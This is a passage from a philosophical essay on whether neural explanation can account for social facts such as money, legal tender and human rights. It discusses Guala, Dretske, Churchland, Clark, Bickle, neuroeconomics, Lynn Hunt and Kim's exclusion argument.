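No two of them can make a direct swap that satisfies both. But if all three will accept salt, Jack can use it to buy Jill's fish, Jill can use it to buy Judy's eggs, and Judy can use it to buy Jack's apples. Everyone then has what they wanted, and Jack has his salt back. In a small group whose members trust each other, they could award each other points for what they supply and remember the totals instead of using salt.

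On this account, people use a currency mainly because they expect others to use it. Guala compares this with French drivers, who keep to the right mainly to avoid crashes rather than fines. So a government can't make something money just by declaring it to be. During hyperinflation, shopkeepers may insist on dollars whatever the law requires. Hindriks reports that Guala would then say the official currency has stopped being money, even if everybody still calls it that.

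In the Indian case, the notes ceased to be legal tender at midnight because the government said so, but on Guala's account they ceased to be money only as people stopped trading with them, which could have happened before or after the deadline. The sleeping farmer has equally little control over the outcome on either account. Whether she can still buy seed with her note depends on whether the seed merchant will accept it, and he has to consider whether his own suppliers will.

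Vooys and Dick object that the same pattern of trading can occur without money. They imagine three communities in which gold changes hands in the same way. In one, people accept gold because they can trade it for other things. In another, they accept it because they like jewellery and gold teeth. In the third, they believe that gold is a lucky gift from the gods, and that politeness requires them to give something valuable in return. On Guala's account, all three use money. Vooys and Dick think only the community that accepts gold for its exchange value has money, while the jewellery lovers are bartering and the believers are following a religious custom.

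Guala could answer that these communities would behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose foreign traders announced that they would no longer accept gold. People who wanted it only for its exchange value would become wary of it, whereas people who wanted it for their teeth would welcome the lower price. If the function of gold includes how people would treat it in such situations, a functional account can distinguish the communities. But this concedes much of what Vooys and Dick want, since the obvious explanation for the different reactions is that people want gold for different reasons. Vooys and Dick also allow that the attitude to exchange value may be subconscious, or only a disposition.

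Vooys and Dick's requirement is less demanding than Searle's in one respect. People have to treat what they exchange as having exchange value, but they need not have any attitude towards the institution of money or form a collective intention. Vooys and Dick therefore think that other theories can meet the requirement. For example, Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, in *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, define money as something people typically acquire because trading costs less when they all settle on the same thing to exchange. In an example from their earlier work, which Vooys and Dick quote, somebody collects tins of mackerel to trade, other people notice and do the same, and the tins gradually become money without anyone deciding that they should.

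In his later paper, Dick argues that money needs both the right attitudes and the right behaviour. He thinks it would be absurd to call jellybeans money if he and his wife agreed that they were, but never traded them, saved them or used them to price things. He concludes that real money requires at least two people. An ashtray can become an heirloom because one person loves it, but nobody can give an object exchange value alone, since someone else has to be willing to accept it in trade.

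Dick admits that a currency with two users would be very bad money for most purposes. On Guala's functional account, money arguably requires at least three people, because two traders can each keep a stock of whatever the other likes and have no reason to settle on one medium. Either way, money requires more than one person, and the argument against explaining it by a single brain needs only that premise.

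These accounts weaken the forgery example, however. If a perfect forgery circulates undetected for years, people accept it for its exchange value and use it in all the ways they use genuine notes. By Guala's standard, and apparently by Dick's, it then seems to be money, or at least to do everything that money does. Circulation can never make it legal tender, because that depends on who issued it. The forgery is therefore good evidence that legal status lies outside the brain of the person holding the note, but weaker evidence about money in the economist's sense.

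### Dretske's vending machine

*Money on My Mind* (2025), a study of how people classify things as money, points out that the powers of banknotes, cards and cheques have little to do with their physical structure. A vending machine seems to be an exception, because it checks a coin's size, shape and weight. It would also release a can for a metal slug that matched the coin in all three, so the coin's value makes no difference to the mechanism.

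The American philosopher Fred Dretske used this machine to raise a problem about minds. Beliefs are commonly thought to be inside people and to cause their behaviour, much as a coin put into the machine causes it to release a can. The coin is money because of facts outside it. If a belief likewise has its meaning because of facts outside the brain, then neurons may cause all of a person's behaviour, and the belief's meaning may contribute no more to it than the coin's value contributes to the machine's behaviour.

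This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Burge's argument against neural explanation. The more the content of a thought depends on things outside the brain, the harder it is to see how that content could cause an arm to move. A reductionist could accept everything Burge says about content and conclude that content is therefore not worth mentioning in explanations of behaviour.

Dretske answered by distinguishing what triggers an event from what set up the mechanism. The coin's shape and weight explain why a can dropped just now, but the machine was built to release cans for metal discs of exactly that shape and weight because such discs are worth money. If the mint issued a lighter coin of the same value, the owner would have the machine adjusted to accept it, and if the government withdrew the old coin, he would want the machine to reject it. Similarly, the baker's neurons explain why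 his hand moves towards the loaf when he sees the note, but his brain came to work that way over years in which such notes bought him flour.

The comparison is imperfect because the machine's owner knows what the coins are worth and has it built accordingly, whereas nobody designed the baker's habits. Critics have also argued that the facts about meaning that Dretske needed are not what shapes a person's behaviour. The baker's habits presumably came from a series of occasions on which particular merchants took particular notes, and a convincing forgery would have trained him just as well. Still, one could hardly explain why all those merchants took the notes without mentioning that the notes were money.

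Another reply is that the neurons and the belief explain different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this with someone hailing a cab. People can hail a cab in many ways, so the physical details of the brain state may explain the particular way the arm went up, while the content of the belief explains why the movement counted as hailing. The entry also describes a difficulty for this reply. If the arm movement is enough for hailing, then the brain state that causes the movement also produces the hailing, without any contribution from the belief's content.

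That difficulty is less serious for payments. Holding out a banknote does not guarantee that anyone has paid, because the arm could move in the same way with a cancelled note. The customer's neurons are therefore enough to explain the movement but not to make it a payment. Similarly, a coin's shape and weight explain why the vending machine dropped the can, but not why using a coin is a purchase and using a slug is theft.

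In a well-known variant from the philosophy of mind, someone moves an American machine that accepts quarters to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal content. A quarter-balboa puts the machine into the same internal state as before, but that response is now correct. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so an engineer would have to know which country it was in to tell whether it was working properly.

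### Including every brain, and everything else

A reductionist can respond to all these cases by saying that social facts depend on the whole physical world, including its past, and not just on one brain. Suppose two worlds match in every physical respect, past and present, including everyone's brain, every bank record and the history of every note. It is hard to see how something could be money in one world and not in the other. In both worlds, the forgery would have come from the same cellar, Modi would have made the same announcement, and the same states would have signed the same treaty. None of the cases in this section counts against this claim, and it fits easily with token physicalism.

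The wider claim is of little use to neuroscience, though, because much of what it includes is not in anyone's brain. The best case for a purely neural version is a group like Jack, Jill and Judy, who keep track of their points by memory. If they have no written records and nobody dies or forgets, perhaps their three brains together determine how many points each has. Even then, Jack's brain would not determine this alone, since the other two could correct him if he remembered too many. In a country of millions, no one remembers everybody else's balance, and the bank's computers record the balances instead.

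The philosopher Brian Epstein doubts that facts about individual people, even all of them together, are enough to settle social facts. In an example in the spirit of his argument, a bakery's ovens and stock are worth slightly more than it owes the bank. An electrical fault destroys the ovens overnight, while everyone is asleep. The bakery's debts now exceed its assets, so it is insolvent by a standard accounting test, though the fault has changed nothing in anyone's brain. The ovens were valuable only because people want bread, but that demand did not change overnight.

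Smit and his co-authors offer a more modest reduction, from institutions to individuals' beliefs, desires and incentives. In their view, the difference between one person who has a reason to collect mackerel tins and a whole society that uses them as money is merely statistical. This may well explain how money works. But a neural explanation would also have to explain each person's beliefs in terms of that person's brain. If Burge is right, this can't be done one brain at a time, because what each person believes depends partly on everyone else.

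### Which explanations need more than one brain

The argument is strongest when the aim is to explain an institution or someone's standing within it. Even a perfect scan of an arrested traveller's brain would not show why she can demand a call to her consulate.

This argument applies only in part to a person's concept of money. What the concept is about may depend on the community, but a person's ability to recognise a coin, remember a price or work out change does not change when a government passes a law.

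Whether a neural account can explain an action depends on how we describe the action. Such an account could explain why the farmer reached under her mattress the next morning and, if it captured her belief that the note was still good, why she took the note to the seed merchant, but it could not explain why she failed to pay him.

Historical changes are different because one person's brain can be an important cause of them. Anyone explaining why India withdrew the notes would want to know what Modi was thinking, and a neural account of his decision could in principle be part of the explanation. But the same decision in the farmer's brain would have left the notes legal tender, because she held no office that gave her the power to cancel them.

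## The case for neural explanation

The Indian farmer stopped relying on her old banknote only once she had heard the announcement, and it took a nervous system to hear it, understand it and change her plans. Defenders of neural explanation start from this point. They can accept that nothing in her brain settled the note's legal status. Their claim is that laws, prices and rights change what people do only by way of nervous systems. (A bank's computer can refuse a card without involving anyone's brain at the time, but somebody had to program it.)

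Higher-level explanations also take much for granted. An economist may assume that people want money without explaining why a number on a screen excites them. A lawyer may assume that adults know what a promise is without explaining how children learn it, or why a reliable man might stop keeping his promises after a brain operation. A historian may record that an idea caught on without explaining why people found it easy to accept. Brain research could help explain all of these.

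### Social concepts as regions in a network

The philosopher Paul Churchland offers the most detailed account of how a brain might hold a social concept. In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998), he argues that moral knowledge is a set of skills, which people learn in the same way that they learn to recognise faces. His model is an artificial neural network, a set of simple connected units loosely based on neurons. Researchers trained one such network on photographs until it could tell faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a few named people from each other. A training program corrected the network's mistakes by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its units, and nobody gave it a definition of a face.

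As a simple example, suppose someone trains a network with only two units in its middle layer to classify the ways a loaf can leave a bakery. Unit A receives a signal of 1 if the customer visibly hands something over and 0 if she doesn't. It multiplies the signal by the weight of the connection, adds a fixed offset, and converts the total t into an activation between 0 and 1 using the formula 1/(1 + e^−t).

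Before training, the weight and the offset are close to zero, so the total is too, and the activation is about 0.5 whatever the customer does. After each wrong answer, the training program changes both numbers slightly, each in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. Suppose the weight ends up at 4.4 and the offset at −2.2. The total is then 2.2 and the activation 0.9 when the customer hands something over, and −2.2 and 0.1 when she doesn't. Suppose unit B comes to respond in the same way to signs that the baker is willing to give up the loaf. Fainter or mixed signs produce activations between 0.1 and 0.9.

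Every scene corresponds to a point in a square, with A's activation as one coordinate and B's as the other. Churchland calls the set of possible points an activation space.

| Scene | A | B | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pays and takes a loaf | 0.9 | 0.9 | Typical payment |
| The baker gives a loaf to a hungry child | 0.1 | 0.9 | Typical gift |
| Someone slips a loaf under his coat | 0.1 | 0.1 | Typical theft |
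| A customer leaves coins on the counter while the baker is in the back room | 0.8 | 0.4 | Nearest to payment |
| A customer says she will pay later and never does | 0.1 | 0.5 | Halfway between gift and theft |

Churchland calls the typical cases prototypes, and the network classifies a new scene by the nearest prototype. The scene with the coins on the counter is 0.51 from the typical payment, 0.76 from the typical theft and 0.86 from the typical gift, so the network classifies it as a payment, though its training included no scene like it. The scene with the unpaid loaf is 0.4 from both the typical gift and the typical theft, so the network cannot clearly classify it as either.

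Churchland thinks that moral ambiguity is like this and that people argue about ambiguous cases by trying to push each other towards a different prototype. The customer's friend might point out that the baker told her not to hurry, which raises B and makes the loaf look more like a gift. The baker's wife might mention how often he has asked for the money. Churchland's own example is abortion, where one side calls the fetus a mindless clutch of cells and the other calls it a miniature person.

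A brain has far more than two dimensions, and few of them would have a convenient name such as "the baker is willing". Churchland puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 10^14. He suggests that training divides part of this space into morally significant and insignificant actions, then the significant ones into good and bad, and then the bad ones into lying, cheating, stealing and so on. He labels his diagram of this space "conjectural", but Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) and another team, whose work UC Santa Barbara describes, have since found different patterns of brain activity for different kinds of moral wrong.

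The account explains some familiar facts about learning. Children need many examples, and simple cases before difficult ones. A child who sees only a narrow or distorted range of examples will learn distorted concepts, however well her brain works. Churchland also concludes that nobody can acquire a good character in a day by resolving to follow better rules. In a later paper, Churchland adds that no living creature could find the relevant rules among all those it supposedly follows and apply them in time to act.

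Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people compare a new case with a prototype or with particular cases they remember, and both theories fit people's behaviour equally well. Weiskopf's *Reductive Explanation Between Psychology and Neuroscience* describes a study by Mack, Preston and Love that used brain activity to compare the two theories. Many participants seemed to rely on remembered cases, while a substantial minority used prototypes or a mixture. These results fit poorly with Churchland's emphasis on prototypes, but they support his larger claim that brain data can help to decide between psychological theories.

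A more basic limit is that the network would represent a perfect forgery exactly as it represents a genuine note, so it could not distinguish people who had really paid from those who had not. Churchland would presumably not object. He says that an adequate theory of the brain would no more be a theory of distributive justice or a body of criminal law than a theory of how stars evolve. It would explain how people come to have such theories and use them.

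### What injuries reveal

Churchland's account also suggests that damage to particular brain areas could impair particular social skills. One of his two examples is a man known as Boswell, a patient of the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio. After a brain infection, Boswell could not form new long-term memories and could remember only about the last forty seconds. He also could not "see evil" in pictures. When researchers showed him emotionally charged and potentially violent scenes, he missed the negative emotions in people's faces and cheerfully made up innocent explanations. His eyes were fine, but the infection had damaged an area that helps people recognise faces and read their expressions.

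The other patient, EVR, was a respected accountant and a faithful husband until his mid-forties, when surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140 after the operation. But within six months he had lost his job for irresponsibility and made ruinous financial decisions, and his wife had divorced him. Scans showed that the operation had damaged an area involved in complex planning and its connections to the amygdala, which apparently handles fear and anxiety. On the Damasios' theory, EVR could still reason about his options but no longer got the bodily feelings of alarm that stop most people from choosing bad ones.

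EVR's case is good evidence that neural explanations can be useful. Someone who knew only that he was an intelligent man with an accountant's training and a family to support would have predicted that he would keep managing his money well. Saying that he became irresponsible describes the change without explaining it, and might lead his wife to think he had stopped caring about her. The scan points to a cause, from which a doctor can infer that lecturing him about prudence is unlikely to help.

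However, nobody could have identified the problem from the scan alone. EVR's decisions were ruinous by the standards of an economy with salaries, savings and contracts. Churchland concedes that common sense and the law partly determine what words such as "normal" and "proper" mean when applied to a moral brain. He also warns against attributing every failure of character to brain damage, and thinks poor upbringing probably accounts for most.

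### Language and joint reasoning

The philosopher Andy Clark agrees that brains work largely by recognising patterns, but thinks Churchland leaves out what people do with words. Churchland had described the rules people can state as a "pale and partial reflection" of their moral character. In *Word and Action*, Clark (2000) replies that this is like calling the plough a pale reflection of our real ability to farm. A plough lets a farmer work land she could not work by hand, and Clark thinks words do something similar for moral thought.

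Labels make hidden patterns easy to learn. Someone new to poker may see little in common between a hand running from nine to king and one running from ten to ace, but the similarity is obvious once both are labelled "straight". Clark also cites an experiment in which researchers trained some chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs that differed, such as a cup and a shoe. These chimpanzees could then judge that two cups and two shoes showed the same relation, while chimpanzees without the training could not learn to do this. Clark finds it plausible that the trained animals recalled the token for each pair and compared the tokens, which is much easier.

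He thinks words such as "promise", "duty" and "right" help children in the same way. The two-unit network had trouble classifying the unpaid loaf because its only categories were payments, gifts and thefts. A child who learns the word "debt" learns to look for an agreement to pay later, so she no longer sees the loaf as halfway between a gift and a theft. She doesn't have to discover the category herself because earlier generations already did.

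Clark also objects that much moral reasoning takes place between people. When a society decides its law on euthanasia, groups with different needs state them briefly, exchange proposals and look for a compromise they can all accept. A theory of how each participant classifies cases would omit most of that. The labels people use can also change what there is to discuss. Clark compares this with finance, where people first traded goods, then contracts to deliver goods later, and then options on those contracts. A recent American example concerned the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. If courts call it a "right to die", people can more easily argue for a right to a doctor's help in dying.

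In his reply in the same volume, Churchland accepts nearly all of this and agrees that an account of brain mechanisms alone would miss "something vital". But he says the same is true of science, which also depends on writing, instruments and institutions. He insists that the underlying skills are older than language. Baboons and wolves share, form alliances and sometimes ostracise each other without being able to state a rule, and a rule against theft is useless to anyone who can't recognise theft.

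Clark's objection does not by itself defeat neural explanation. People hear and understand words with their brains, so a better neural theory could explain how a child learns the word "debt". But it would have to take the word, and the practices that go with it, as given. Churchland makes a similar concession about history. He thinks modern societies have made great moral progress since the Book of Exodus, which allowed an owner to beat a slave so long as the slave survived. Yet he believes the average modern North American has little better character than someone in the ancient Levant, and that most of the progress lies in institutions. If so, a theory of the brain might explain how a child in either society learns the local rules about slavery, but not why the rules are so different.

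Churchland expects neuroscience eventually to change institutions such as courts and schools. They rely on everyday ideas about belief, desire and intention, which he compares with ancient astronomy. Sailors could navigate by it, but they were sometimes hundreds of kilometres off course. He hopes a deeper theory of human nature will guide these institutions better. This is a prediction about future science. The successes he can cite so far, such as the explanation of the patient EVR's behaviour, add to the everyday ideas without replacing them.

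### Intervening on cells

The philosopher John Bickle gives psychology a smaller role in explanation. He calls his position "ruthless reductionism" and bases it on what molecular neuroscientists do in the laboratory. They intervene on cells or molecules in an animal's brain and track its behaviour with a test that psychologists already accept as a measure of something such as memory or attention. If the intervention changes the behaviour in the expected way, and the researchers can identify the steps between the molecules and the muscles, Bickle thinks they have explained the behaviour directly.

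His main example, in a 2006 paper, is how mice remember each other. An adult mouse sniffs and investigates an unfamiliar young mouse. If the two meet again and the adult remembers the young one, it spends less time investigating. In 2000, Kogan, Frankland and Silva used this test on mice with a mutation affecting CREB, a protein that helps switch on the genes neurons need for lasting memories. The mutant mice recognised a young mouse after thirty minutes but not after a day. Ordinary mice living in groups still recognised one a week after a two-minute meeting. Drugs that stopped the brain from making new proteins also impaired long-term memory but not short-term memory.

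Bickle concludes that the molecular account explains why the memory lasts. Psychologists were needed to discover the phenomenon and design the test, and he thinks their theories will remain useful guides to research. But he holds that once the molecular explanation is complete, the psychological one adds nothing. Weiskopf calls this kind of view methodological reductionism, on which psychological explanations are temporary substitutes for neuroscientific ones. Methodological reductionism is a much stronger claim than token physicalism.

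The experiments are impressive because they show causes rather than correlations. They also suggest how neuroscience might explain why a social practice fails. If a baker who sells on credit takes a drug that stops his brain from storing new long-term memories, he will know at noon who owes him for that morning's bread, but he will have forgotten by the next day. His customers might think he never asked for the money because he was generous, when the drug would be the explanation.

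The same molecules would explain much less about why he normally does ask. CREB contributes to many kinds of long-term memory, so it doesn't distinguish remembering a debt from remembering the way home. By the proportionality standard discussed earlier, it is a good explanation of why he remembers anything the next day, but not of why he asks this customer for five euros. Mice can also recognise each other without having any concept of debt.

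Kogan and his colleagues also found that isolating a normal mouse for a day disrupted its long-term social memory, which complicates Bickle's conclusion. Bickle could reasonably answer that isolation must act through molecules too. But a keeper who wanted mice to remember each other would find it more useful to know that they need company than to know every molecular step by which isolation affects them.

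The categories that psychologists use also may not match parts of the brain. Psychologists distinguish memory for general facts, for particular episodes and for one's own life, but Weiskopf cites research showing that retrieving all three involves a common network of regions. A strict reductionist might infer that they are a single kind of memory. One could also infer that a useful psychological distinction needn't correspond to separate brain regions. If ordinary memory raises this problem, there is little reason to expect the concept of a debt to have its own brain region.

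### Whether economists can ignore the brain

This dispute is more practical in the case of money, because neuroeconomists, who study economic decisions by measuring brain activity, claim that their results should change economics. In 2005 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec argued that money is directly rewarding, and that economists are wrong to assume people value it only for what it will buy. They based this on brain studies suggesting that money activates the same dopamine circuits as attractive faces, funny cartoons, sports cars and drugs.

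If getting money is pleasant in itself, parting with it may be unpleasant in itself. This could explain behaviour that otherwise looks odd. For example, someone might choose a telephone contract with a flat monthly fee, even though paying per call would cost her less, because the flat fee spares her a small pain each time she makes a call.

The brain evidence alone does not establish that people value money directly. The same circuits might respond to money because people expect to buy pleasant things with it. In Serious Science's *Neuroeconomics of Money*, the economist Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde complains that most neuroeconomists have given little thought to what money is. He says they use it in experiments as a convenient substitute for reward, because volunteers supposedly never tire of receiving it. He finds more promise in Stephen Lea and Paul Webley's distinction between money as a tool,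 which people want for what it does, and money as a drug, which affects them as though it met a biological need.

In "The Case for Mindless Economics", the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer rejected the use of neural evidence in economics. They argued that economic models contain no assumptions about the brain, so no fact about the brain can refute them. When an economist says that a customer gets more utility from a loaf than from five euros, they take this to mean only that she would choose the loaf, not that it would give her more pleasure. In their view, the evidence for or against the model is what people choose, and how neurons produce those choices is a question for other researchers.

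Suppose one telephone customer chooses the flat fee because each payment hurts, and another chooses it because she hates surprises. If they would make the same choices at every combination of prices, an economist can use one model for both. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, a brain scan that distinguished the two customers would reveal something interesting about people but wouldn't show that the economics was wrong.

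The philosophers Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova replied in 2008 that economists should neither replace their theories with neuroscience nor insulate them from it. They think neuroeconomists should look for the mechanisms behind choices. An economist who knows the mechanism may be able to tell when a model will stop working, which is hard to tell from a model that only summarises past choices. If the telephone company started charging for each call automatically and sending a single bill, the customer who dislikes paying might switch to paying by the call, while the one who hates surprises would keep her flat fee. Gul and Pesendorfer could say that economists would soon discover this by watching what the customers chose, but the company would like to know before it changes its prices.

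This is a good reply to the claim that economists never need to know why people choose as they do, but a weaker argument for studying neurons in particular. "Paying hurts her" is a psychological explanation, and the company could find this out by asking customers or running a small trial. Craver and Alexandrova seem to recognise this, because they say that neuroeconomics will be worthwhile only if it changes how economists think about decisions or how neuroscientists think about the brain.

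Bourgeois-Gironde discusses one candidate for neural explanation, money illusion, which is the tendency to attend to the number on a wage or price and neglect what the money will buy. For example, a worker may prefer a 2% pay rise when prices go up by 4% to a 1% pay cut when prices stay the same, although the rise leaves her about 1.9% poorer and the cut only 1% poorer. Bourgeois-Gironde argues that repeated trading does not always eliminate the illusion, so economists' models of what people expect should include a term for it. Brain research might explain why the illusion persists, but economists would still need to observe how people respond to wages and prices to estimate the size of the term.

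### Why money might spread easily

Bourgeois-Gironde also thinks the brain may help to explain why so many societies have adopted money. He estimates that money is about 7,000 years old, which is too recent for a special "money area" to have evolved. He suggests that the brain instead reuses older circuits, including visual circuits that process natural things such as food and faces. If he is right, money may have spread partly because it suited abilities people already had.

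Bourgeois-Gironde has also simulated societies of very simple agents that learn only from reward. He provisionally concludes that such agents can settle on a common money without thinking ahead if the market already has a suitable structure. When the structure is less suitable, the agents need to be cleverer. Macaques are a useful comparison because they are good at judging probabilities but have trouble storing goods now to get something better later. He doubts that such abilities would lead to money in a species that hasn't built an environment in which to use them.

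These ideas may help explain why people in general find money easy, but not when particular societies adopted it. The simulations also contain no neurons. An agent that learns from reward would behave the same way whether it were made of brain cells or computer code, so if the simulations explain the spread of money, they explain it at the level of learning and markets.

### Novels, brain changes and human rights

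The historian Lynn Hunt makes a bolder claim, that novels helped the idea of human rights spread. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), she asks how Thomas Jefferson could call it self-evident in 1776 that all men have certain rights, when the English Bill of Rights of 1689 had spoken only of the rights of Englishmen. She credits much of the change to novels written as letters, especially Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and *Clarissa* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*, whose heroines face families, employers or lovers who try to control them. By following the heroines' private thoughts, Hunt argues, readers learned to feel for people of another sex or class and to see that they had inner lives like their own. Some readers wrote to Rousseau that they had howled at Julie's death. Hunt argues that accounts of torture also taught readers to imagine another person's pain.

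Hunt also writes that this reading had "physical effects that translated into brain changes" and that these re-emerged as new political concepts. Delgado, in *Watching the Opera in Silence*, notes Hunt's emphasis on "individual minds", meaning those of ordinary people as well as famous thinkers. Hunt emphasizes them because, she argues, a change in social context can't be the whole explanation, since people create a new context by having similar new experiences and influencing each other. She concludes that any account of historical change must eventually explain how individual minds changed.

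It is reasonable to demand an account of how minds changed, and this demand resembles the claim that social facts affect people only through their nervous systems. But one can give such an account without mentioning brains, for example by saying that readers of *Pamela* came to think that a servant's wishes mattered and that her employer had no right to override them.

Hunt's critics doubt that the neural step in her argument adds anything. She supports it by pointing out that conditions such as autism show that empathy has a biological basis. A review in The American Prospect calls the argument "at best a stretch", objecting that she has no evidence that reading novels changes the brain, or any account of how such a change would produce a concept such as human rights. Reading almost certainly does change the brain, since anyone who remembers a book has presumably had some lasting change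 there. But this applies equally to other kinds of books, so it can't explain why novels in particular should have led to human rights.

The historian David Bell, writing in the London Review of Books, asks how the physical effects of reading about torture compare with those of watching it or suffering it. He also points out that many people embraced the new rights without reading novels. In 1790 a speaker in Toulouse told a unit of National Guardsmen, in the local dialect, that absolutely everyone had an equal right to justice. Most of these men had probably never read Rousseau, while the leaders who tried to crush the Revolution certainly read novels. Hunt could answer that the ideas spread from novel readers to everyone else. But the later converts would then have acquired the concept from speeches and declarations, without the training in empathy that she describes.

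Delgado accepts that fiction builds empathy but thinks its effect depends on whom the stories are about. Much early American fiction celebrated settlers, soldiers and men who fought Indians, and he suggests that it taught readers to sympathise with them rather than with their victims. If he is right, we would need to know what was in American and European books to explain why attitudes to rights differed. Changes in readers' brains would not explain the difference, since both sets of books caused them.

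Hunt herself uses a different kind of explanation for how rights spread after 1789. France extended political rights to Protestants, then to Jews and then to some free black men, and each extension made it harder to justify excluding the next group. Hunt calls this the "inner logic" of human rights. Leebaw (2008), in her review of *Inventing Human Rights*, observes that the emphasis has by then shifted from the empathy of the privileged to the outrage of people still without rights. An excluded group could press its claim by pointing to the wording of a declaration, even if the deputies who heard it had never been moved by a novel like *Clarissa*.

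Brain research could still contribute to Hunt's theory. Bell asks why she concentrates on novels when theatre and painting also encouraged audiences to identify with the people they saw. If experiments showed that reading someone's private letters engages the brain's response to other people's suffering much more strongly than watching a play does, Hunt would have part of an answer. But the experimenters would have to test present-day readers, and they would need independent evidence that the response was empathy, such as whether the readers went on to help anyone.

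## The view that the right level depends on the question

Explanatory pluralists think that no single level best explains everything about money or rights, because people ask different questions about them. They disagree with Bickle, who expects molecular explanations to make psychological ones redundant, and with anyone who thinks neurons never matter to economics. As Robertson and Wilson point out, a "why" question can have several correct answers. Lightning and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, since it is very unlikely that both started it. But lightning and climate change can both explain the fire, one at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate.

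Almost anyone could accept this much. The harder task for pluralists is to work out which explanation suits which question.

### Rather than what?

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued in 1981 that we can't answer a why-question until we know which alternative the questioner has in mind. In his best-known example, a priest asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocers.

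"Why did the woman in the bakery pay?" is just as ambiguous. If the alternative is stealing the loaf, she probably paid because she is honest or afraid of getting caught. If the alternative is paying by card, she may have used cash because the card machine was broken. The explanation of why she paid five euros rather than four involves the price of flour and what other bakeries charge. She may have held out the note with her left hand rather than her right because a stroke has weakened her right arm. Hardly any fact about her helps explain why notes rather than shells circulate in her town. That explanation involves taxes, a central bank and how easily people could gather shells for themselves.

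Garfinkel also used contrasts to show that a detailed explanation can fail to answer the question being asked. Suppose a rabbit lives in a wood full of foxes, and one of them eats it. The exact paths of both animals explain why this fox ate the rabbit that afternoon, rather than another fox the next day. They don't explain why the rabbit died young rather than surviving. The number of foxes explains that, because on a different path the rabbit would probably have met a different fox. Similarly, a recording of the woman's neurons might explain why she held out the note at 9.04 rather than 9.05, but not why people in her town pay with notes rather than shells.

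But some contrasts are better explained at the neural level. EVR, the accountant in the previous section, managed his finances well before his brain operation and began to ruin them afterwards, so an explanation of the change has to include the operation.

### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit asked how a higher-level fact can explain anything if particles do all the causing. In one example, someone heats water in a sealed glass flask until the flask cracks. Particular molecules broke the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule or other would hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures that certain electrical events happen without being one of them. They call an account of the actual molecules that broke the glass a process explanation.

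Prices can work the same way. Suppose the baker raises the price of a loaf from five euros to six and sells a tenth fewer loaves. One customer goes to the supermarket, another switches to rolls, and a third gives up bread. The new price made it very likely that some customers would stop buying, whoever they turned out to be. An economist who knows this can infer that sales would still have fallen if those three had kept buying, which nobody could infer from a complete account of what happened in their brains.

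Jackson and Pettit accept that the temperature, unlike the molecules, does not itself produce the crack. A reductionist might take this as an admission that all the real causes are at the lowest level.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's exclusion argument turns this worry into a case against mental causes. *The Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* introduces the argument with a boy called Timothy, whose mother wires him to an electrical device before church. When the collection plate reaches him, she presses a button, the shock opens his hand, and his money falls into the plate. The electricity fully explains why the money fell, so no generous thought was needed. When a child gives money in the ordinary way, his neurons also seem to be enough to open his hand.

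Applied to the woman in the bakery, Kim's argument runs as follows:

1. Her decision to pay depends on physical facts. It could not have been different unless something physical had been different too.
2. Being a decision to pay is not the same property as being any particular kind of physical state. (Fodor's argument from multiple realization supports this premise.)
3. The movement of her arm has a sufficient physical cause, which includes the activity of her motor neurons.
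4. An event has no more than one sufficient cause, unless it is overdetermined, as when two assassins shoot a man at the same instant and either bullet would have killed him.
5. Her arm movement is not overdetermined in this way.
6. Therefore her brain state moved her arm, and its being a decision to pay contributed nothing.

Kim thought the way to save mental causes was to give up premise 2 and reduce the mental to the physical. *Grounding Causal Closure or Something Near Enough* sets out a related argument that concludes only that every mental event is a physical event, which a token physicalist can accept. Kim's argument is more threatening because it concerns properties. Even if her decision was a brain event, it might have moved her arm only because of its electrical properties, not because it was a decision to pay.

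Premise 4 is the most vulnerable. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* argues that Kim relies on overdetermination without analysing it precisely. Interventionists object that he treats a cause as fully producing its effect, which leaves nothing for another cause to contribute. For an interventionist, the woman's decision caused her arm to move if changing the decision would have changed the movement. If a friend had told her that the loaf was stale, she would have decided not to buy it and her arm would have stayed at her side, so her decision was a cause. Some changes to her neurons would also have kept her arm still, so her neural activity was a cause too, and neither cause excludes the other. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues along these lines that a property can be a cause even if it depends on physical properties without being identical to any of them.

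The philosopher Michael Baumgartner replied that this test is too easy. To find out whether a drug works, researchers must change the drug and hold everything else relevant fixed. A fair test of the decision would therefore change it while holding her brain state fixed, which premise 1 rules out. *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* describes Woodward's answer, which uses an example about headaches. Alcohol makes a headache more likely, other drinks make it less likely, and the total a person drinks is the sum of the two. Nobody can change the total while holding both amounts fixed, but that is a fact about addition and doesn't show that the total has no effects. Woodward thinks it is equally misguided to demand that researchers hold the brain state fixed while changing the decision.

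The dispute continues. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) reports an argument by Alexander Gebharter that causal Bayesian networks, the diagrams of variables and probabilities that interventionists rely on, support Kim. Rellihan has since argued that Woodward's own framework creates problems for mental causes.

But a defender of neural explanation would have trouble using Kim's argument. Neurons depend on molecules just as decisions depend on neurons. If dependence on something more basic stops decisions from being causes, it seems to stop neurons from being causes too, leaving causes only at the level of particle physics. Kim tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the competition is between a property and whatever realizes it in the same object, not between an object and its parts. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works.

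### Mechanisms within mechanisms

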